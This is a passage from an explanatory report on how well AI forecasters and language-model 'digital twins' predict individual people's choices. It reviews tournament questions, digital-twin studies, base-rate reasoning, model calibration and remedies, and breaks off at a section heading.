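The study is weaker evidence about accuracy than a tournament would be. Li and colleagues mainly wanted to see how the models reasoned, and did not intend the study as a forecasting benchmark. They finished the paper on 18 March, and chose the moments and wrote the questions knowing how those first days had gone. They asked five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly, which favors the days when something happened. A forecaster working at the time would also have had to judge the many days on which an expected attack did not come.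 The 42 questions about one week of one war are far from independent, because a model that wrongly expects a short war may get several wrong for the same reason.

### Questions that depend on one person's choice

Tournament scores would be most useful for judging how well forecasters predict a leader if many of the questions depended on one person's decision, but the published examples suggest that few do. The examples in the table come from ForecastBench, Metaculus's contests, the Good Judgment Project and Harford's article, and some are shortened.

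| Question | What decides it | Mainly one person's choice? |
|---|---|---|
| How many vehicles will Tesla deliver in the first quarter of 2026? | Many buyers and a large company | No |
| Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record? | The weather | No |
| Who will win the Nepali elections? | Millions of voters | No |
| Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup? | How two people and their teams play | No |
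| Will the EU make Serbia a candidate for membership by 31 December 2011? | The EU's governments, which must all agree | No |
| Will OpenAI file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026? | A few executives and directors | Partly |
| Will Ukraine hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia? | Leaders and parliament in Ukraine, and Russia | Partly |
| Will Vladimir Putin be president of Russia at the end of 2030? | His choice, his health and his rivals | Partly |
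| Will the US attack Iran? | Chiefly the American president | Yes |

A question can name a person without testing whether anyone can predict that person's choices. Messi presumably wants to score as often as he can, and the question is whether he will. Putin may want to remain president until 2030 but fail or die first. Only the question about Iran depends chiefly on one person's decision, and Iran's behavior could still change the answer.

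Writers picked these nine examples to illustrate other points, so the examples cannot show what share of all questions are of this kind. In ForecastBench, the share is unlikely to exceed half and is probably far smaller, because half of the questions come from data series and one person's decision seldom settles such questions.

The main results give no separate scores for questions about what a specific person will decide. The Forecasting Research Institute divides its scores by source, into dataset and market questions. Metaculus divides its spring scores by format, and found that the bots did worse than the Pros on yes/no and multiple-choice questions but better on numerical ones. Questions about a leader's decision are usually yes/no or multiple-choice, but the gaps were small and Metaculus advises readers not to put much weight on them. Scores by topic would not isolate these questions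 either, since "politics" includes elections, which millions of people decide.

A good overall score could hide very poor forecasts about individuals. If a system had a Brier score of 0.10 on 475 questions but did no better than always answering 50% on another 25 that depended on one leader, its overall score would worsen only to 0.1075. Similarly, a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms found good calibration overall but consistent over- or underestimates in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

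Organizers could score these questions separately, but a single contest may have too few of them. If ten of the 99 questions in the spring contest had depended on one person, the margin of error on those ten would have been about eleven points, three times that of the whole contest. At that rate, with three contests a year, Metaculus would need more than three years to collect a hundred such questions, and the bots would have changed completely by then. It would be quicker to write a set of questions about whether named officials will sign, resign, veto or attack by a certain date, and give them to people and machines at the same time.

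Machines should do well on some of these questions. De Neufville reports that Preseen's system followed Vatican newsletters to forecast the Pope's travels. A papal trip is largely one person's choice, but the Vatican announces it in advance, so a system that reads widely has an advantage. That advantage shrinks when a leader has not decided yet or has told nobody.

Governments also often need to know how a leader will respond to their actions, for example whether he will withdraw if they impose sanctions. Forecasters call this a conditional question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. In November 2026 the researchers he spoke to were preparing a new test, and still thought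 that machines trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions.

Even an accurate answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose a government asks whether a foreign leader is more likely to attack if the government sends an aircraft carrier to the region. Governments send carriers when an attack already looks likely, so the correct answer may be yes even if the carrier would deter him. The government needs to know what difference the carrier would make, and no tournament can score that directly, because the leader either faces the carrier or doesn't. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play it again.

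## Experiments that simulate one real person with a language model

Experiments with digital twins are entirely about individuals, whereas few tournament questions depend on one person's choice. Researchers collect a volunteer's answers to many questions, give some of them to a language model, and check whether the model can reproduce the rest. They can then test how much information about the volunteer helps by removing it and measuring how much worse the model does.

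### How researchers build and score a twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults with a language model. An AI first interviewed each volunteer for about two hours. It followed a script that other researchers had written for a study of American life, starting with the volunteer's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. The volunteers spoke about 6,500 words each on average. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money.

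To make a twin, the researchers put a volunteer's interview transcript, survey answers or both into a prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They then asked it each survey question, with the volunteer's answer to that question removed from the prompt. They also dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so a perfect score would be an unfair standard. The researchers therefore had the volunteers repeat everything except the interview two weeks later. The volunteers agreed with their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. In the latest version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, twins with both the interview and the survey agreed with them 72.8% of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the normalized accuracy:

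$$\frac{72.8}{79.5} = 0.916$$

The twins therefore reproduced people's answers about 92% as accurately as the people themselves did. The widely quoted figure of 85% in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* comes from an earlier version that used an older model and only the interviews.

### How a model can score well without knowing the person

Normalized accuracy adjusts for people's inconsistency, but not for how easy the questions are to predict. On many survey questions, most people give the same answer. In this sample, predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, which is a normalized accuracy of 75%.

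| Method | Agreement with the person | Normalized accuracy | Share of the possible gain over the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | Below zero |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin given demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin given the interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
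| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, guessing the most common answer scores zero, much as predicting the base rate does in a skill score. The best twins score 67%, which is still a large gain. The twins that had only demographic facts fall from 76% to 5%, because they did little more than give the most common answer.

Normalized accuracy can exceed 100%. If everyone answered a question at random, with an 80% chance of "yes" each time, people would repeat their own answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always answered "yes" would be right 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy would be 118%, even though no information about an individual could improve the prediction.

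Park and colleagues also asked the twins of 200 volunteers for probabilities. Twins given only demographic facts were well calibrated but had a skill score of just 3%. They resembled the forecaster who gives every bill a 20% chance of a veto. The interview raised the score to 21%, and the interview and survey together raised it to 28%.

Another check was to ask the model the same questions without telling it anything about the person. Twins given only demographic facts matched these generic answers 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. Twins given the interview and survey matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's answers 73% of the time. When these richer twins differed from the generic answer, they matched the person about two thirds of the time. Their answers clearly reflected information about the individual, although the model took some of them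 straight from the interview. The interview directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave the model grounds to infer it for about four in ten.

The advantage disappeared in the economic games, where volunteers made choices such as how much money to share with a stranger or put into a common pool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most detailed twins missed a volunteer's choice by 0.29 on average. Twins with only demographic facts missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. The volunteers' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal people's values and how they see themselves without showing how they act when incentives change. For predicting a leader, this failure matters more than the success on the survey, because the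 games were the only part of the study in which people's choices had consequences for themselves and others.

Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, so they have an interest in the results. But they collected the data before founding it, and they report the failure on the games prominently.

### Nineteen studies with new questions

Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the developers' own test, language-model twins of the participants were 71.7% accurate, which is 87.7% of the participants' test-retest consistency. The 71.7% includes partial credit for near misses, so it is not comparable with Park's 72.8%. The test did not compare the twins with simpler ones that had only demographic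 facts.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies and recorded in advance the 164 outcomes they would measure, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a particular job. A total of 1,784 people took part in at least one study. If a person answered 5 on a seven-point scale and their twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.833 for accuracy.

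| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model given no information about the person achieved 88% of the full twin's improvement over random answers. Adding hundreds of the person's answers to the 14 demographic facts did not significantly change accuracy.

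The extra answers did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who score higher than others have twins that also score higher. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs miss by one point on average, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, though. If the answers follow a bell curve, the twins' answers rank two people correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

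Park's study reports a much higher correlation of 0.86 for personality, but it instead measures how well a twin matches the pattern of one person's five traits. People have much of that pattern in common. Twins given only demographic facts reached 0.73, even though their errors were as large as those from predicting the average score for everyone.

Peng and colleagues identified five distortions. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes and were closer to the model's generic answers than to the real person's (insufficient individuation). They were also closer to the demographic twins' answers than to those of the people they represented (stereotyping). The twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance (representation bias). They also differed from the participants in their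 attitudes, for example by expressing more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms (ideological bias). They tended to answer correctly factual questions that many participants got wrong (hyper-rationality).

Accuracy also varied by type of question, with higher correlations for questions about personality, conflict and helping others than for questions about politics or those where one answer was more socially acceptable. The twins probably leaned towards the acceptable answer.

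The main results come from GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, but the best correlation from any model or setting the researchers tried was only 0.232. When Park and colleagues checked their own twins for the same five distortions, interviews and surveys reduced most of them. The newer model and the choice of questions may each explain part of this difference. Park's team predicted answers to a standard survey from other answers to the same survey, while Peng's team wrote many new questions on unrelated subjects.

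### Getting the average right

A company planning a product may only need to know how customers will respond on average. Twins can be useful for this even if their answers don't match the right customers. Wang and colleagues point out that randomly shuffling a set of twins' answers among the people they represent would not change the average or the spread. The shuffled answers would still look realistic but would contain no information about any individual.

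The researchers wanted to know whether language-model twins of real people could reduce the number of people a study needs. They reconstructed 12 behavioral studies with Twin-2K-500 and found that the twins could reproduce average effects but showed little about who differed from the average. They then tested the twins on how supporters of each American party think the other side sees them, a subject that should have suited the twins better because knowing someone's party should help a great deal. Newer models and richer descriptions improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people the researchers would have to ask.

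Researchers can correct some of a twin's errors by using real people's answers. If twins consistently rate everything one point too high, researchers can measure the error with a small human sample and subtract it. But this kind of correction can't add missing information about individuals. For someone advising on a single leader, well-calibrated averages are useful only as a base rate.

### Richer data and more training

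The best argument for twins is that these experiments gave them too little information, or the wrong kind. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) gave three fairly small models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, an annual survey of the same households, and tested the models on 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the highest correlation, from a different model, was 0.59. At that correlation, a twin's predictions correctly identify which of two people scored higher about 70% of the time.

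One of the models scored 65% to 66% with no information about the person, and its full twins scored about 11 points more. The extra information helped most on questions where the model's generic answer was usually wrong. Giving the model all of a person's answers, instead of only basic demographic facts, raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions and 2.2 points on the easiest third. This is good evidence that the twins were using the information about individuals.

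Kinzinger and Hartmann think their correlation was about three times as high as Peng's because the household panel contains more distinctive information about each person. But they drew the test questions at random from the same pool as the information they gave the twins, and many of them were about work, housing, income or migration. If a woman has already said that she is retired, her answer to a question about her working hours is easy to predict. The correlation may therefore be high partly because the test questions were so similar to the information given to the twins.

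Park and colleagues also improved predictions by training a smaller model on other volunteers' answers to the same survey questions. Given a person's interview and survey, the model agreed with that person 75.2% of the time, more often than the much larger Claude model did. Given only demographic facts, it agreed 62.2% of the time, so most of the gain depended on knowing the person. This method needs hundreds of other people who have already answered the same question, so it is hard to apply to decisions that very few people have faced, such as whether to attack a particular country.

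The data may also contain too little information to predict the new answers well. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on all the earlier answers and up to 650 people's answers to each new question, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given nobody's answers to the new questions, did as well as this model did after training on about 180 people, so they used the available information quite well.

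The Fragile Families Challenge, an earlier project that the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, showed the same problem with real lives. In it, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their parents in more than 4,000 American families when the child was 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables for each family, covering the child's birth to age nine. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and hardship, and roughly 5% in the other outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple formula that used four variables.

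A digital twin usually predicts answers that a person gave within days or weeks of the interview. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the outcomes came six years after the last data used to predict them, enough time for parents to lose jobs or families to move. Forecasting what a leader will do next year is similarly difficult because the decision will depend partly on events that haven't happened yet.

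### Sounding like someone and judging like them

A twin can be convincing because it writes like the person. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats with two hidden players and decides which one is somebody the judge knows. They built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and had the author's friends and colleagues act as judges. Judges chose the system over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, but chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20.

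Neither result differs clearly from chance. With only 20 rounds, judges' true rate of choosing the real author could be from about 43% to 82%. The players also discussed imaginary problems, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and the rules barred personal questions that would have revealed who the real author was. The game therefore tested whether the system could pass for the author in a short chat, not whether it could predict the author's decisions.

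Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TwinVoice*, gave models a person's past messages and asked them to pick that person's real reply from four options. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5 was right 60% of the time and the majority vote of human judges 66%, compared with 25% for guessing. Both could tell a good deal about a person from their writing, but they were shown the real reply and only had to distinguish it from three wrong ones.

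Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, compared a model's predictions from simulated conversations with its predictions from real ones. They used recorded video calls between strangers, who had rated afterwards how much they liked each other. The researchers built AI twins of 710 people from their other calls, had the twins of each of 355 pairs talk to each other, and asked the model how much each person would like the other. Its ratings correlated at 0.277 with how much the real pairs liked each other on average, close to the 0.321 it achieved by reading the real conversations.

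The twins were much worse at identifying which person in a pair liked the other more. They picked correctly in only 53% to 54% of pairs, which is not clearly better than guessing. Comparing the two people's average ratings of their other partners worked about as well, at 56%. The twins' ratings were also too low, at about 4.4 out of 7, compared with 6.0 from the real people. Telling a twin its person's usual rating largely corrected this, but the twin then mostly repeated that rating instead of adjusting it for the new partner.

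Training the twins to sound more like the people they simulated did not help, and in a second, exploratory round it made the predictions worse. Many of these twins began repeating whole sentences. Ye and colleagues also fitted a small statistical model to 574 other real calls, to predict a person's actual ratings from the twin's impressions and the person's questionnaire and past ratings. This improved the predictions slightly, although the main planned test narrowly missed statistical significance.

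These experiments suggest that a simulated leader can have the right vocabulary, grievances and jokes and still make the wrong choices.

### From volunteers to leaders

A foreign leader will not sit for a two-hour interview, so an adviser would have to build the twin from speeches, posts and other people's accounts. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on ordinary people. The researchers gave four models a person's Facebook posts and had each model complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. They compared the results with the answers the models gave without seeing any posts, and with scores drawn from the general population.

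The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and longer collections were not reliably better than short ones. The models were most accurate for people near the middle of each trait's scale. For people at the extremes, the predictions were often too close to the average, or accurate at only one end of the scale. This would be a serious weakness if leaders tend to have unusual personalities. The study used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may make better predictions from the same posts.

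A famous leader is in one way an easier subject than these volunteers, because the public record includes decades of speeches, biographies and actual decisions, and a model has probably read much of it in training. But Park's volunteers were talking to a researcher's machine about their own lives and had little to gain by giving misleading answers. Leaders speak to reassure allies, frighten enemies or win votes, so their speeches are a less reliable guide to what they will do.

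Leaders also face choices that no survey includes. Peng and colleagues tested the twins for the default effect, which is people's tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected for them. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the classic result was in their training data, which is a form of leakage. A twin given a crisis that resembles a famous one may likewise reproduce the behavior of leaders described in history books.

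Hyper-rationality could be just as misleading. Suppose a president plans an invasion because his generals have told him that the enemy will surrender within three days. If a twin's information shows that the enemy is well armed, it may predict that the president will hold back. To predict the invasion, it would have to reason from the president's mistaken belief instead of from the facts.

An adviser also cannot test a leader's twin the way researchers test a volunteer's. Even with 150 test questions, the measured accuracy of a single volunteer's twin has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A leader has made far fewer comparable decisions, and the model's training data probably includes how they turned out. The twin's accuracy also cannot be compared with the leader's own test-retest consistency, because nobody can ask a leader to make the same decision about a war again two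 weeks later.

An adviser can test whether a forecast depends on the leader's profile by swapping in another person's, as Ye and colleagues did. If the probability of an attack stays about the same, the client should treat it as an estimate of what anyone in that office would do. If the probability changes, the adviser still has to compare the forecasts with the leader's later decisions to learn whether the real profile makes them more accurate.

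## Experiments on rare events, base rates and overconfidence

The decisions governments most want to predict, such as an invasion, a coup or a resignation, are rare. Even good evidence that one is coming will often be a false alarm, because leaders often make threats they don't carry out. Psychologists have studied how well people account for this since the 1950s, and researchers now give similar problems to language models.

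### What a warning is worth

Suppose that 2% of comparable threats lead to an attack, and that a warning system flags 90% of real preparations and 10% of bluffs. Of 1,000 threats, 20 are real and 980 are bluffs. The system flags 18 of the real ones and 98 of the bluffs, so only 18 of the 116 flagged threats lead to an attack. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.02\times 0.90}{0.02\times 0.90 + 0.98\times 0.10} = 0.155$$

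The flag raises the chance of attack from 2% to 15.5%, which is a good reason to look harder, but the odds are still more than five to one against an attack. Without a flag, the chance falls to 0.2%. A second flag from an equally accurate system would raise the chance from 15.5% to 62%, but only if the two systems make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they read the same satellite photographs.

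In 1955 the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen pointed out that a valid test can cause more errors than it prevents. For example, if 20 of 1,000 threats are real, a test that flags 90% of real threats and 10% of bluffs will wrongly flag 98 bluffs and miss 2 attacks. An analyst who follows the test will be right 90% of the time, while one who always predicts "no attack" will be right 98% of the time. Following the test would produce fewer errors only if more than 10% of threats were real, because only then would most flagged threats lead to an attack.

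The system is still useful to an adviser who correctly converts its flags into probabilities, as the Brier scores for the same 1,000 threats show.

| What the adviser states | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% every time | 0.0196 | 0% |
| 15.5% after a flag, 0.2% otherwise | 0.0172 | 12% |
| 90% after a flag, 0% otherwise | 0.0816 | −316% |

The adviser in the last row has confused the share of real preparations that the system flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

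### Engineers, lawyers and vivid descriptions

In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested whether people make this kind of allowance. They told one group that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another that they had interviewed 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read short descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful and ambitious father of four who ignored politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

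Both groups had the same evidence about Jack, so their answers should have differed only because of the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that he was an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times as high in the group with 70 engineers. But *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recounts that the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities. They seem to have judged how much each person resembled a typical engineer and largely ignored how many engineers there were. People used the base rate correctly when Kahneman and Tversky gave them no description, but when they got a description with no useful information about the person's profession, both groups answered about 50%.

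A larger repetition found a milder error. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the paper behind the dataset that researchers used to build digital twins, showed Jack's description to about 2,000 Americans. The average answer was 52% when the group had 30 engineers and 68% when it had 70. People used the base rate, but too little. The odds differed by a factor of about 1.9, when they should have differed by a factor of 5.44. Someone who says 52% in the first case should say about 86% in the second.

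Psychologists have long disputed how general base-rate neglect is. *CogBias* (2026) lists the main works. Maya Bar-Hillel argued in 1980 that people ignore base rates that seem irrelevant to the case. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people reason much better with counts, such as "18 of 116", than with percentages. Jonathan Koehler argued in 1996 that psychologists had overstated the fallacy, partly because real problems seldom come with a single clear base rate. His objection applies strongly to predictions about foreign leaders, so forecasters need to choose a base rate carefully, but they should still use one.

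### Language models on the same problems

Current models make almost no mistakes when a problem states the base rate and the test's accuracy. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gave several models problems with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% and tests of known accuracy, including one with the same 90% and 10% rates as the warning system above. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were nearly perfect. Models have only recently become this accurate. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested older models and found that Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two of ten questions about beliefs rationally, while its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered all ten rationally.

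Four smaller models did much worse when Jhang put the numbers into a story, missing the right answer by 11 to 26 percentage points on average. A fifth, which reasoned before answering, was almost exactly right. Jhang did not test the three leading models on the stories, but they would probably do well too.

An adviser working on a real crisis has a harder problem, because nobody supplies the base rate or the accuracy of the evidence. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate these numbers themselves. The models were told about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, before and after learning that one of the two had just performed surgery, and how often doctors and nurses operate. Their final answers were close to what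 Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates, about as close as people's were.

In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, which meant the base rate couldn't affect the answer. Similarly, a model that assumes no leader ever moves field hospitals to a border as a bluff will treat field hospitals as proof of an attack. Question order also affected the answers. Claude put the chance that the surgeon was the doctor at 100% in all 210 sessions when it first estimated how often doctors and nurses operate, but its median answer was 95% when it made that estimate last. Near 0% or 100%, a difference of that size can lead a model to rule out a real risk.

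Jhang also tested whether vivid personal detail misleads the models. One sketch describes Tomasz, who hikes every weekend with a camera and records every bird he sees. He cannot be more likely to drive a truck and belong to a birdwatching club than to drive a truck. Most people made this kind of mistake in a well-known later experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on its higher reasoning setting, correctly rated such combinations as less likely than the single statement. Detail still had a slight effect when Jhang asked about the statements in separate conversations. The three leading models then rated the combination 2 to 3 points higher, relative to the single statement, than when they saw the statements together. An adviser who asks a model about one detailed scenario, such as an attack following a humiliating summit, should therefore also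 ask about an attack for any reason.

### When a famous name replaces a neutral one

To test whether names distort a model's reasoning, *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) proposed replacing "Taylor Swift" with "Lauren" in a probability problem and checking whether the answer changes. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports a similar test in which models rated applicants' suitability for leadership based only on job applications that contained very little information. Giving the applicant a famous person's exact name raised the rating by 0.22 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Similar names, and names that shared only the first name or surname, had almost no effect, so the ratings apparently reflected the models' information about the celebrity.

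A source's name can also affect a model's answer. In an example from *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a model changed its advice on a share from "buy" to "hold" when the analysis came from a retail investor's blog instead of JP Morgan's top analyst, even though the company's figures were the same.

Names don't always have this effect. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), models scored texts about international conflicts once with the countries named and again with the countries, leaders and capitals disguised. The two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly (0.97 for Claude, where 1 is perfect agreement), perhaps because the texts gave the models plenty of other evidence. A famous name seems most likely to distort an answer when there is little other evidence, as is often the case with a foreign leader's plans.

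None of these experiments asked what a named person would do next. In such a forecast, an answer that changes when the leader is named is not necessarily wrong, because the name brings in a record of past behavior. An adviser can run the forecast with and without the name and ask the model which facts explain the difference. The name has added evidence if the answer includes specifics, such as three earlier deadlines that the leader let pass, but it has probably added a stereotype if the answer includes only the leader's reputation for toughness.

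### How often confident models are wrong

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, and the models could not search for news.

| Model | Right as a yes/no call | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 31% |
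| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 (extended reasoning) | 65% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 15% |

A calibrated forecaster would be wrong less than 10% of the time at that level of confidence. Nel also reports that only Claude beat the base rate, with a skill score of about 6%, and that GPT-5.2 had a very poor Brier score of 0.433. Those results are less reliable. Nel asked each model for a yes/no answer and the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a probability below 50% only once. It was evidently giving its confidence in its own answer, so the scoring treated many confident, correct "no" answers as confident mistakes. This problem affects the error rates in the table much less.

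Claude mostly followed the instruction, and its errors on unlikely events are worrying. It gave 36 events an average chance of about 5%, and seven of them happened. If its forecasts had been well calibrated, about two would have happened.

Newer models are not consistently better. In Li and colleagues' test on prediction-market questions, also without search, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1's. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 0.234, worse than the 0.216 it would have scored by always stating the base rate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and also found that newer models were not always better calibrated, though two of the 15 had better Brier scores than the human tester. Systems that search for news and combine several forecasts do far better, as the tournaments show.

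Good scores are little evidence that a forecasting system estimates very small probabilities well. The agent in Murphy (2026), *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, cannot submit a probability below 2%. If a threat that the warning system has not flagged has a true chance of 0.2%, the agent's forecast would be at least ten times too high. At 2%, the error would add only about 0.0003 to its expected Brier score, which would hardly matter in a tournament, but a government that used such forecasts to monitor hundreds of these threats would expect far too many attacks.

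### Revising a forecast on new evidence

A good forecaster also has to change a probability by the right amount when news arrives. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested this with EvolveCast, a benchmark of 1,613 pairs, each matching a Metaculus question with a news headline. They asked models for a forecast before and after each headline and compared the change with the shift in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. The models revised their forecasts too little. When they stated their own probabilities, they matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) only 22% to 35% of the time. Asking directly for the direction raised the best result to 49%, but also showing the larger models all the earlier headlines made them less accurate.

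The design probably exaggerates the fault. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to register a move from 60% to 65%, and the crowd's estimate may have changed for reasons other than the matching headline. All six models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result may not apply to leading models.

### Choosing a comparison class

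An adviser needs a starting estimate, and for a unique leader several may be reasonable. Suppose a president has given a neighboring country a deadline. One adviser counts public threats of force by all leaders and finds that 20 of 1,000 led to an attack. Another counts this president's own deadlines and finds that 3 of 12 did. The first count is large, but most of those leaders were in quite different situations. The second covers the right person, but 3 of 12 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

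| Comparison class | Starting point | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leaders' threats | 2% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| This president's deadlines | 25% | 75% | 3.6% |
| Equal weight on both | 13.5% | 58% | 1.7% |

The same flag implies a 15.5% or a 75% chance of attack depending on the class chosen, so the choice of class matters more than the warning. The adviser can report both figures and the weight given to each: "About 16% if he behaves like most leaders who make threats, and 75% if he behaves as he has before. Before the flag, I considered the two equally plausible, which makes 58% now." The combined figure is higher than the simple average of 45% because flags are more common when attacks are more common, so the flag is also evidence that the president's own record is the better guide.

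The adviser must not count a fact twice. If the comparison class contains only threats backed by troop movements, the base rate already reflects the troops, and the adviser can't use them again as evidence that this threat is real.

### Remedies and their measured gains

The easiest remedy to try is a better instruction. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 instructions on four models from 2024, using 100 questions from ForecastBench. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23.

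| Instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Consider several comparison classes | −0.004 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

None of the improvements was statistically significant after correction for the number of instructions tested, but the harm from the "Bayesian reasoning" instruction clearly was. With that instruction, forecasts were an average of 20 percentage points away from 50% instead of 13, but they were no more accurate.

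In Jhang's study, telling four mostly small models to work through the arithmetic cut their average error from 5.05 to 0.76 points. But a template with separate lines for the starting probability and the shift due to the evidence made three of five models worse. Murphy found that forecasts were less accurate when the model applied Bayes' rule to its own estimates of the strength of each piece of evidence than when it revised its probability informally. Bayes' rule is correct, but it multiplies any errors in those estimates, so it is safest where records can supply the numbers instead.

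Murphy's agent also keeps a running summary of the evidence for and against, with a current probability. This raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but did not help GPT-5.4.

Averaging separate runs is more dependable. Murphy found that accuracy rose as the number of runs increased to five. On one question, the standard deviation across runs was 0.20. That much random variation adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score of a single run, but only 0.008 to that of an average of five independent runs. Asking for several estimates in one answer doesn't have the same benefit. When Jhang's four models gave five weighted estimates at once, their average error on the Bayes problems roughly doubled, from 5.05 to 10.51 points.

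Recalibration uses a forecaster's record to correct future forecasts. If events given a 90% chance have happened only 75% of the time, a formula fitted to the past forecasts lowers the next 90% forecast towards 75%. In Murphy's preliminary tests, this raised the Brier Index of the model Kimi K2.5 by 0.72 points with access to market prices and by 1.48 points without it. For a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.16, a gain of 1.48 points would reduce the score to about 0.148. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear gain.

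A correction fitted to forecasts about many people can also leave a large error in forecasts about one erratic leader. Errors are even harder to find when the events are rare. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 100 independent events a 2% chance each has a 13% chance of seeing none of them happen. A forecaster whose "2%" events actually happen 5% of the time has a 12% chance of seeing two or fewer in 100, and would then look well calibrated.

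## Predicting people who conceal or mislead

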